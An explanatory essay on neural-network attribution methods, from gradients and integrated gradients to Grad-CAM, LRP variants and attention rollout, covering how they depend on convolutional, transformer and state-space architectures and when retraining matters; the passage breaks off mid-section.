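# Attribution Methods Across Neural Network Architectures, and When the Model Must Be Retrained

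## What attribution methods compute and how they are checked

An attribution method takes a trained neural network and one input, and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. If the network diagnoses disease from medical scans, the scores could show a doctor which part of the scan led to the diagnosis. Developers mostly use the scores for debugging.

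In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) tested two attribution methods on GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. GoogLeNet outputs one score per class for each photograph, and for one photograph the top class was "fireboat". The two methods highlighted different pixels as responsible for that label. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the older method, gradient times input, favoured irrelevant pixels, while their own method, integrated gradients, brought out the distinctive parts of the image. The pictures alone can't show which method correctly identified the pixels the network relied on.

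A feature is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a pixel, a square patch of an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Internal features are patterns that the network computes between its input and output. An attribution is the full set of scores that one method returns for one input. An attribution for an image is also called a map. The architecture is the layout of the network's operations and doesn't include its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most classifiers have a backbone, which turns the input into internal representations, and a classification head, the last layer or layers, which turns those representations into class scores.

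A network's raw score for a class is called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. A class's probability can rise just because the other logits fall, so *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images typical of a class. Sundararajan and colleagues define their method for outputs between 0 and 1. Two studies can therefore apply the same method to the same network but explain different quantities, one the logit and the other the probability.

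Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model used to reach its output. Whether a map looks sensible to a person does not establish whether it is faithful. For a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also gave high scores to the leaf. The method may have been wrong, but a classifier may well use leaves as evidence for butterflies.

### Four formulas and one worked example

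Write $f(x)$ for the output to explain and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, where the size of each weight shows how strongly its pixel influences the score. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives. The plain gradient method uses these as scores:

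$$\text{gradient}_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

(For their maps Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign and kept the largest value across the three colour channels.) One backward pass through the network yields all the scores at once. What they measure is how fast the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, which is not the same as how much of the output the pixel accounts for. Gradient times input moves toward the second quantity:

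$$\text{gradient} \times \text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is exactly the feature's term in the sum. In a network it can fail badly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ is the most common nonlinear step in image networks. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature a score of zero, even though it is the only input.

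Integrated gradients repairs this by comparing the input with a baseline $x'$, made up of baseline values that stand for absent features (black pixels, say). It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line is close enough.

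Occlusion needs no gradient. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a single feature the score is

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

In one of their photographs, of a dog with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the dog's face.

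A small function shows how far apart the four can be. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4\,\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1)\big) + x_1x_2$$

at the input $(2, 1)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$. The first term contributes 4 and the product contributes 2, so the output is 6; at the baseline it is 0.

The first term is flat at $x_1 = 2$, so the gradient contains only the slopes of the product, which are $x_2 = 1$ for the first feature and $x_1 = 2$ for the second. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2 for each feature. Integrated gradients uses the path $(2\alpha, \alpha)$. The first term has slope 4 over the first half of the path and slope 0 over the second half, so its average slope is 2. Multiplying that by the distance 2 gives $x_1$ an attribution of 4. The product adds $2\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1$ to $x_1$ and $\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1$ to $x_2$. For occlusion, $f(0,1) = 0$ and $f(2,0)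 = 4$, so the output falls by 6 when $x_1$ is set to zero and by 2 when $x_2$ is.

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Occlusion | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the rankings differ. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, gradient times input gives a tie, and the other two methods rank $x_1$ first by the same margin but with different scores. Occlusion's scores add up to more than the output because removing either feature removes the whole product, so the product is counted twice.

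Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching the features from baseline value to actual value one at a time and averaging the change in output that each feature makes over every possible order. Here they give 5 and 1, as integrated gradients does. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the two methods differ for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ and Shapley values split it equally between the two features.

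The attributions also depend on the baseline. With the baseline moved to $(1, 0)$, integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 1.5, while occlusion gives 1 and 2. Both now rank $x_2$ first, for the same function at the same input, because the first term's increase occurs below $x_1 = 1$ and no longer counts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point using only the product $x_1x_2$, and regard both results as valid answers to different questions.

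That is fair for toy functions, but for real images the choice is awkward because no pixel value means "no pixel here". Black is a common baseline, but integrated gradients then gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, including the pixels that make up a black cat. The usual alternatives are the average training image, a blurred copy of the input and random noise. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word with a vector of zeros, which they note doesn't correspond to any valid input.

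### How two architectures carry the signal

A convolutional network first detects patterns in small areas of an image, then combines them over wider areas. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, over a 224-by-224 image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where its pattern occurs. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Four more convolutional layers process the output of the layer below in a similar way, so each position draws on a wider area of the image. The result is a 6-by-6 grid with 256 internal features at every position. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so its top left corner describes the top left of the image. Fully connected layers then combine all 9,216 numbers into class scores. Many later networks instead average each internal feature over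 the grid and apply one linear layer. Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, draws its map from the final grid and relies on the grid keeping the image's layout.

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers. The original design adds one more, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. In every layer, self-attention lets each token draw on all the others at once: the network computes a weight for each pair of tokens, passes the weights through a softmax, and updates each token with a weighted sum of information from the rest. A residual connection adds the token's old content back in. At the end the classification head reads only the class token. Evidence from a patch therefore has to reach that token through attention at some layer, and after the last exchange the patch tokens have no influence on the output at all.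 Attention rollout, a method specific to transformers, follows these weights from layer to layer. Newer designs vary the scheme. Swin confines attention to local windows, EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a cheaper linear form, and neither has a class token, as Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) describe in *Does Explainability Transfer?*

All the formulas above run on either kind of network, since they need only outputs and gradients. But a formula can run and still give wrong scores, so researchers have looked for a way to check the scores themselves.

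### Removing features to check the scores

The most common check is the deletion test, which removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output or accuracy falls. If the scores are faithful, it should fall fast. Samek, Binder and colleagues set out an early version for colour images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by attribution, and replaced them one at a time with random colours, highest score first. After 100 squares, they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They averaged the fall in the class score over all the steps and 5,040 images per dataset.

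Damaging any 15% of a photograph may hurt the classifier, so a drop in its performance means little without a comparison. Samek and colleagues therefore also removed squares in random order. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 50% without the top-scored pixels, and to 70% without an equal number of random ones, only the extra 20 points are evidence for the attribution. This difference was smaller for the two scene datasets than for ImageNet, which Samek and colleagues put down to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere.

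Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backward through the network while keeping its total constant, performed best on all three datasets. All five of the paper's authors had helped to invent it. The plain gradient beat random order on the MIT Places dataset, at least for the first squares, but did worse than random on SUN397, another collection of scenes, even though the classifier was the same. Samek and colleagues argued that the classifier's gradients are less reliable on SUN397 because it was trained on MIT Places, so SUN397 images lay outside its training data. They didn't test that explanation, but it suggests a problem with the whole procedure.

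The difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. A photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike any normal training image. When the score drops, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may only be responding badly to an unusual image. An accuracy figure alone can't distinguish the two, but the model's new prediction sometimes helps. When the dog's face was covered, Zeiler and Fergus's classifier switched to the tennis ball, which was also in the photograph. That looks much more like lost evidence than a bad response to an unusual image.

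Sarpong and Commey point out that if two features are always equal in the data, inputs such as $(1, 0)$ never occur. The functions $f = x_1x_2$ and $g = x_1^2$ then agree on every input that training could contain, so training gives no reason to prefer one over the other. However, at $(1, 1)$, setting $x_2$ to zero takes $f$ from 1 to 0 and leaves $g$ at 1. The drop accurately describes $f$, but it doesn't show that $x_2$ provides evidence that $x_1$ lacks, since $x_1$ alone is always enough to give the right answer.

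Comparing with removing pixels in random order partly solves this problem, but only if both kinds of removal are equally unfamiliar to the model, and often they aren't. Following a map concentrated on one object leaves a solid hole in the image, while random order leaves scattered specks. The effect of removal also depends on how the model was trained. Simonyan and colleagues blanked out random parts of their training images, so holes presumably disturbed their network less than most.

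Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished the effects of damaging the data from faults in the model or the attribution method. Nine years later, Sarpong and Commey still say the main limitation of tests that remove the top features is that they produce inputs unlike the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues responded to the problem by arguing from axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have, while other researchers retrained the model.

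### Two questions, and why anyone retrains

One question is whether a method developed and tested on one architecture can be trusted on another. There is reason to doubt it. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the same methods on eight backbones by how often the highest-scored pixel fell within a box around the object, and the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical order. (That measures where the maps point, which is not yet faithfulness.)

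The other question is whether finding the important features requires retraining. Computing the scores does not, because none of the four methods changes the model's weights. Judging whether the scores can be trusted is harder, and "retraining" can refer to several procedures with different aims. Strictly, it means training a model again from its starting point, usually on altered data, whereas fine-tuning continues from the weights the model already has.

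The first purpose of retraining is to test an attribution. Researchers also delete the top-scored features from the training images, train a new model on what is left, and measure its accuracy. The best-known version is remove and retrain (ROAR). The new model is familiar with images that have missing features, but it may not rely on the same features as the original. In the case of the two equal features, deleting $x_2$ would not reduce the new model's accuracy, even if the original model was $f$ and depended completely on $x_2$.

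Retraining can also change the model being explained. A developer might fine-tune a classifier on images with missing patches to make a later deletion test fairer, or penalise it during training for large gradients on features known to be irrelevant. The attribution then describes the altered model, so it is misleading if people keep using the old one.

The remaining purpose is to build a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the original, without changing the original's weights. The surrogate may be a small linear model fitted around a single input or a whole network trained to produce explanations quickly. The explanation is only as good as how well the surrogate matches the original.

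## What each method assumes about the network

Unlike the gradient methods and occlusion, several popular methods rely on particular layers in their calculations. When an architecture lacks those layers, researchers must use a different layer, write new rules, or leave the method out.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) has the shortest derivation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, designed it for convolutional networks that average each internal feature over the final grid (global average pooling) and then apply one linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of internal feature $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of grid positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight of internal feature $k$ for class $c$. Zhou and colleagues set the head's constant term to zero, so the logit is

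$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\sum_{i,j}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Both steps are linear, so the order of the sums doesn't matter. The bracket on the right is the CAM score of one grid position, and the scores of all positions add up to the logit. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image gives the map. (Zhou and colleagues leave out the factor $1/Z$, which only rescales it.)

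For example, a grid with two positions, left and right, might have two internal features with values $(4, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$ and weights 2 and −1. Each feature averages 2, so the logit is $2\cdot2-1\cdot2=2$. The left position scores $(2\cdot4-1\cdot1)/2=3.5$ and the right scores $(2\cdot0-1\cdot3)/2=-1.5$, which sum to the logit.

This algebra covers only the last step, from the grid to the logit. Overlaying the grid on the photograph also assumes that each position mostly reflects the pixels beneath it, which is roughly true of convolutional networks.

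AlexNet and VGGnet, two standard image classifiers of the time, end in fully connected layers that mix all the positions through several nonlinear steps. They have no single weight per internal feature and class, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed everything after the last convolutional stage, added a new convolutional layer, average pooling and a linear layer, and fine-tuned the result on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs. Training from scratch worked about as well. GoogLeNet already ended in average pooling, but its final 7 by 7 grid was too coarse for good maps, so they altered the network to produce a 14 by 14 grid.

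| Network | Top-1 error, original | Top-1 error, altered | Top-5 error, original | Top-5 error, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGGnet | 31.2% | 33.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | 11.3% | 13.2% |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | 19.5% | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, two extra layers | 42.6% | 44.9% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

Zhou and colleagues describe the usual drop in accuracy as 1–2%, which fits the top-5 error figures (how often the right class is missing from the network's five best guesses) better than the top-1 figures. The bigger problem for attribution is that the map explains the altered network, so a hospital that runs the original AlexNet would get maps of a different model, with different weights and mistakes.

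Grad-CAM removes that problem. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the learned weight with the average gradient of the logit over the grid:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

If the network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the gradient at every position is $w^c_k/Z$, and so is the average. The sum inside the ReLU is then exactly the CAM score, which is again 3.5 and −1.5 in the small example. The ReLU turns the −1.5 into zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it because they wanted only evidence for the class and found that maps without it sometimes highlighted other things too. With the ReLU, the scores no longer add up to the logit.

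Every network with a convolutional grid has the gradients Grad-CAM uses, so the method needs no new layers or training. It can also explain outputs other than class scores, and Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to single words in image captions. But with a head unlike CAM's, the averaged gradients that Grad-CAM uses as weights are only an approximation, and averaging can discard information the output depends on. Suppose a feature has the values $(3, 1)$ at two positions and the head subtracts the right value from the left. The logit is 2 and depends entirely on this feature, but the gradients are 1 and −1, so their average is zero and the map is blank. This can happen with fully connected layers but not with a head that averages the grid.

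Grad-CAM also gives a blank map on the original vision transformer if it is applied to the last layer, as is usual. The patch tokens take the place of the grid. For example, a 224-by-224 image cut into 16-by-16 patches gives 14 rows of 14 tokens. After the last transformer block, the classification head uses only the class token, so changing a final patch token does not affect the output. The gradient for each patch token is therefore exactly zero, and so is every $\alpha^c_k$.

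Reading the tokens slightly earlier fixes this. For ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer with a class token, Nishankar and colleagues used the normalisation layer at the start of the last block, which is also the usual choice in a popular Grad-CAM library. The last block's attention comes after this layer, so the patch tokens can still affect the class token and therefore have gradients. The final layer works for Swin and the other backbones without a class token, because they end in a spatial grid.

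Moving the target layer makes the calculation possible, but the original derivation still doesn't hold. Softmax attention now comes between the tokens and the logit, so the weights are slopes of a nonlinear function. The patch tokens have also exchanged information in every earlier block, so a token in the top left corner may carry evidence from the bottom right. Nishankar and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Grad-CAM's highest score often misses the object on EfficientViT. They attribute it to linear attention, which gives every grid position access to the whole image, and to an unusually flat final grid. That can't be the full explanation, because softmax attention in ViT-B/16 also reaches the whole image, and Grad-CAM's highest score mostly stays on the object there.

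Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied them by the finer maps from guided backpropagation, an older method that carries the gradient back to the pixels. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient wherever a ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the gradient itself is negative, so a path counts only if its influence is positive at every ReLU. Most vision transformers use GELU instead of ReLU, a smooth function that lets small negative values through. On those models, code that changes only the ReLU units would return the plain gradient. The fine detail is easy to overrate even on convolutional networks. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for both classes.

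### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses more of the architecture than Grad-CAM does. It passes the logit backward through the layers, giving each internal feature, and finally each pixel or token, a share of the logit called its relevance. Under the conservation rule, the relevance in every layer adds up to the logit.

Conservation leaves open how each layer divides its relevance. Bach and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2015, divided it in proportion to what each input had contributed. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give the rule for a linear layer $z_j=\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j$ as

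$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance that arrives at output $j$, $R_i$ is what input $i$ receives, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a layer with no constant terms has inputs $(2, 1)$ and outputs $z_1=x_1+2x_2=4$ and $z_2=3x_1-x_2=5$, and that relevance 8 arrives at the first output and 5 at the second. The inputs contributed 2 each to $z_1$, so each receives half of the 8. They contributed 6 and −1 to $z_2$, so they receive 6 and −1 from the second output. In total, $x_1$ receives 10 and $x_2$ receives 3, which add up to the 13 that arrived at the outputs.

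Constant terms complicate this. If the second output had a constant of 5, $z_2$ would be 10, and the inputs would receive only 3 and −0.5 of its relevance. The remaining 2.5 would go to the constant, which isn't part of the input. Bach and colleagues counted this relevance as preserved by treating the constant as one more neuron. A more practical problem is the noise created by large contributions that nearly cancel. If an output of 1 comes from contributions of 100 and −99, a relevance of 1 turns into scores of 100 and −99. A variant called the γ-rule reduces this noise by giving positive contributions extra weight. Achtibat and colleagues needed it for the linear layers of vision transformers but not for language models, whose attributions showed no visible noise.

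The weighted sum feeds into a function such as ReLU, which has one input and one output, so all the relevance passes through. These two rules cover a network made only of weighted sums and such functions. Sarpong and Commey note that with ReLU and no constant terms, the rules give the same scores as gradient times input.

The linear rule requires one factor in each product to be a fixed weight. Self-attention in a transformer doesn't meet this requirement, because it multiplies each token's value vector, which holds the information the token passes on, by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. If $y=ab$ with $a=3$ and $b=2$, gradient times input assigns 6 to $a$ and 6 to $b$, for a total of 12, which is twice the output.

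The attention weights come from a softmax, where raising one weight lowers all the others, so no output can be attributed to a single input. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the numbers in a token and divides by their standard deviation. A token $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, -1)$, and so does $(5, 1)$, or any pair with the larger number first. The slope is therefore zero, and gradient times input gives both numbers a score of zero, although later layers depend on the result. Longer tokens can have nonzero slopes, but their scores still add up to zero, because multiplying all of a token's numbers by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged.

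### How researchers rewrote the rules for attention

Early versions of LRP for transformers avoided some of this. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads, the parallel units within a self-attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input tokens. In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor as constants. Multiplying a value by its attention weight then becomes a linear step. In RMS normalisation, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, each output then depends on a single input, so relevance passes through unchanged.

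Achtibat and colleagues say that treating attention weights as constants improved the attributions considerably. However, relevance can then no longer flow into the calculation that produced the weights, so the attributions miss any influence a word has through them. Suppose the word "not" makes a model attend to "good" but adds little information of its own. "Good" can then receive nearly all the relevance and "not" hardly any.

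AttnLRP sends relevance through the softmax as well. Let $x_i$ be the numbers that enter the softmax, $s_i$ the attention weights that come out and $R_i$ the relevance arriving at those weights. Achtibat and colleagues replaced the softmax with its best linear approximation around the actual input, which gives

$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Suppose the softmax turns the inputs $(1.10, 0)$ into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the first weight has relevance 4 while the second has none. The first input receives $1.10\times(4-0.75\times4)=1.10$ and the second receives zero. The remaining 2.90 goes to the constant term of the linear approximation.

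Achtibat and colleagues disagreed mainly over whether that loss is acceptable with Ali and colleagues, who wanted strict conservation and no constant term. Achtibat and colleagues answer that a softmax over $N$ numbers returns $1/N$ for each when they are all zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They add that most strict versions became numerically unstable. Their argument is reasonable, but the rule has an odd property. Adding 1 to both inputs changes the relevance from $(1.10, 0)$ to $(2.10, -1)$, with the same total, even though the attention weights don't change.

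The product of attention weights and values is zero when both are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues saw no case for a constant term there. Their rule gives each contribution its proportional share, then splits the share equally between the attention weight and the value. With $P_{ji}$ for the attention weight of token $i$ in the update of token $j$, $V_{ip}$ for entry $p$ of token $i$'s value vector and $O_{jp}$ for the output, Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, write the attention weight's half as

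$$R(P_{ji})=\sum_p P_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp}+\varepsilon}$$

If attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 multiply values of 4 and 2, the output is 3. When that output has a relevance of 3, the first weight-value pair receives 2 and the second receives 1. Each pair's share is split equally between its weight and its value, so the first weight and value receive 1 each, and the second weight and value receive 0.5 each. Shapley values split a product of two numbers the same way when both baselines are zero.

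### State-space models

Mamba models process a sequence without attention. They keep a running state, which they update at each token, so the cost grows in proportion to the length of the text. With single numbers in place of vectors, the core is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t,\qquad y_t=c_t\,h_t$$

In older state-space models, $a$, $b$ and $c$ were fixed after training, so the ordinary linear rule would have worked. Mamba computes them from the current input, which lets it keep or discard information depending on the token.

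Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, applied gradient times input to Mamba and found three layers where the total changed. One was the activation function SiLU, $y=x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1. At $x=2$ the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18, because the slope includes the change in $\sigma(x)$. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant brings the score back to 1.76. In the state update they also treated $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ as constants, so that the model looks like an older state-space model around this input.

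The third fault was in the gate that multiplies the state-space output by another quantity computed from the input, where relevance doubles, as in any product. Treating one factor as constant would also have solved this, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treated half of the product as constant, which lets both factors receive relevance and did better in their comparison. The whole method needs only a few code changes to mark these quantities as constants before computing gradient times input.

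The MambaLRP paper tests conservation, meaning whether the attributions sum to the model's output, on a language model and an image model. The sums from plain gradient times input were far from the output, while those from MambaLRP were close, with the remaining gap due to constant terms in linear and convolutional layers. The repair therefore corrects the total as intended, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness, because giving every token an equal share of the logit would conserve the total perfectly.

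Like Ali and colleagues' version, MambaLRP misses a token's influence on how much of its state Mamba erases. This influence can be the main reason a token matters, but it runs through $a_t$, which MambaLRP holds constant.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout uses much less of the network. Its inputs are the attention weights from every layer, averaged over the heads. The procedure estimates how much of each original token ends up in the token that the classification head reads. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, noticed that attention weights alone leave out the residual connections, and added them to the calculation. In the usual form, with $P_\ell$ for the attention matrix of layer $\ell$ and $I$ for the identity matrix, rollout starts from $T_0=I$ and repeats

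$$T_\ell=\tfrac12\,(P_\ell+I)\,T_{\ell-1}$$

Each row describes one receiving token. Take a text classifier with two tokens and two layers whose head reads the first token, and let

$$P_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.8\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging each matrix with the identity gives

$$\tfrac12(P_1+I)=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tfrac12(P_2+I)=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

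The first row of their product, second layer times first, contains the attribution. The first token scores $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.1=0.52$, and the second scores $0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.9=0.48$.

Leaving out the identity matrices would give 0.28 and 0.72, so the ranking depends on how much weight the residual connection gets. Rollout always gives it half the weight, but in a real transformer the attention output may be much larger or smaller than the residual content it is added to, and the proportion can vary by layer and by token.

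Rollout also ignores the information tokens pass on. If the second token's value vectors were all zero, it would add nothing to the first token, yet rollout would still give it 0.48. The formula leaves out the classification head too, so on a photograph of a dog and a cat the map is the same for both classes. It also leaves out the fully connected layers inside each transformer block, where, as Achtibat and colleagues point out, language models store much of their factual knowledge. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) rightly describes rollout as showing propagation through attention without tracking how the network's internal values change. *GMAR* (2025), a variant of rollout, uses gradients to weight the attention heads, so its calculation takes the output into account.

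Even when a model has attention weights, the rest of its architecture can cause problems for methods that use them. In many language models, each token can attend only to earlier ones. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model, which took images and text, and found large artefacts on the last two image patches. The paper suggests that the restriction on attention caused them.

Some variants of rollout replace the attention weights with more detailed layer-by-layer scores. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) found that multiplying these scores across layers can shrink them to almost nothing. ALTI-Rollout gave nearly blank maps on the vision transformer ViT Base but competitive ones on another, EVA Large. GlobEnc-Rollout had the problem only on EVA Large. A method that worked on one of these networks therefore didn't always work on the other, even though both are plain vision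 transformers.

### Where the rules run out

Nishankar and colleagues tried to apply rollout and AttnLRP to seven vision transformer backbones and reported results for one, ViT-B/16. They left both methods undefined on Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S, MobileViT-v2 and two sizes of EfficientViT. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) also used rollout on a plain vision transformer but not on Swin-Tiny.

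The reasons differ for the two methods. Rollout takes its scores from the class token's row in a matrix that covers all the tokens, and the six other backbones have no class token. Swin also computes attention in separate windows, so it has no single matrix covering all the tokens. Joining the windows and choosing a row to read would amount to a new method with its own assumptions.

For AttnLRP, the gap is mostly in the software. Its published toolbox has no specific rules for these forms of attention and falls back on generic ones, so Nishankar and colleagues chose not to present the output as AttnLRP. That was sensible, since a poor result could have come from the generic rules. But Swin still uses a softmax and matrix products inside each window, and the AttnLRP rules for those steps don't depend on the number of tokens.

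In DynamicLRP, Lee and Millan Arias describe the AttnLRP toolbox as a set of modified copies of individual models: Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Each new architecture needs another copy. DynamicLRP instead attaches its rules to elementary operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax. Software such as PyTorch already records these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP goes through the same record backward.

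PyTorch stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of $a+b$ is 1 for both terms, so it doesn't store $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones, and then completes the division. With rules for 47 operations, it handled 99.92% of the 31,465 recorded steps in 15 architectures, including Mamba and the speech model Whisper.

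That figure measures whether a rule exists for each step. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on VGG16, ViT-B/16, RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large. None of these models uses windowed or linear attention, so the doubts about Swin and EfficientViT remain.

Rules for elementary operations also involve choices. For a sum $a+b$, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting the relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values. If $a=3$, $b=-1$ and the relevance is 2, their rule gives 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the ordinary linear rule gives 3 and −1. Both pairs add up to 2, but only the linear rule shows that $b$ lowered the result.

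Another problem is that AttnLRP can give different attributions for two linear attention programs that compute the same function. Without the softmax, and leaving aside normalisation, the output is the product of three matrices called queries, keys and values. A program can multiply queries by keys first or keys by values first and get the same result, and linear attention is efficient because it uses the order that needs less computation. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors in each multiplication. If the program multiplies queries by keys first, the values receive half of the relevance and the queries and keys a quarter each. If it multiplies keys by values first, the queries receive half.

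Researchers keep adding LRP rules for parts of the transformer that earlier versions left out. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) assigns relevance to the positions of tokens as well as their content. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' approach applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the fully connected ones. Two studies can therefore report "LRP" results for the same transformer but have run different calculations. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the conservation rule along with the map, and for transformers that has to include the rule used at each softmax, product and normalisation layer.

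## The argument for restriction, and what can be proved

When an architecture lacks a layer that a method needs, the software fails or the map comes out blank, and the researcher notices. A method that runs on a new architecture and returns a plausible map is harder to judge. The argument for restricting methods to the architectures they were developed on is about this case:

1. The reasons to trust an attribution method are assumptions about how a network works, or tests of the method on particular networks.
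2. A new architecture may break the assumptions, and nobody has run the tests on it.
3. Therefore the reasons for trust do not carry over to the new architecture.

The conclusion of the weak form of the argument is that nobody should trust the method on the new architecture until someone has tested it there, and this follows from the premises. The conclusion of the strong form is that nobody should use the method there at all. This needs a further premise, because a lack of evidence that a method works isn't evidence that it fails. That premise is sometimes available. For example, simple algebra is enough to prove that Grad-CAM gives a blank map on the last layer of the original vision transformer.

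The strong form also needs a rule for which differences between networks matter. The differences that matter are those that affect the method's assumptions. If every difference mattered, nobody could use a method on a newly designed model, because any new network differs from the tested ones in some way, even if only in depth.

Sarpong and Commey claim that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they sort these into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference input to compare with, which path to follow between the two inputs, which nearby inputs to sample, and which quantity to pass back through the network. Only the last choice is about the network's layers, so a change of architecture is a much more direct problem for LRP than for integrated gradients or occlusion.

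### Networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a principle, *implementation invariance*, that seems to make architecture irrelevant. An attribution method satisfies this principle if it always gives identical attributions to functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks that give equal outputs for every input. The rationale is that training can produce different weights that compute the same function, and it would be odd for the explanation to depend on which weights it produced.

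They give two small networks as an example:

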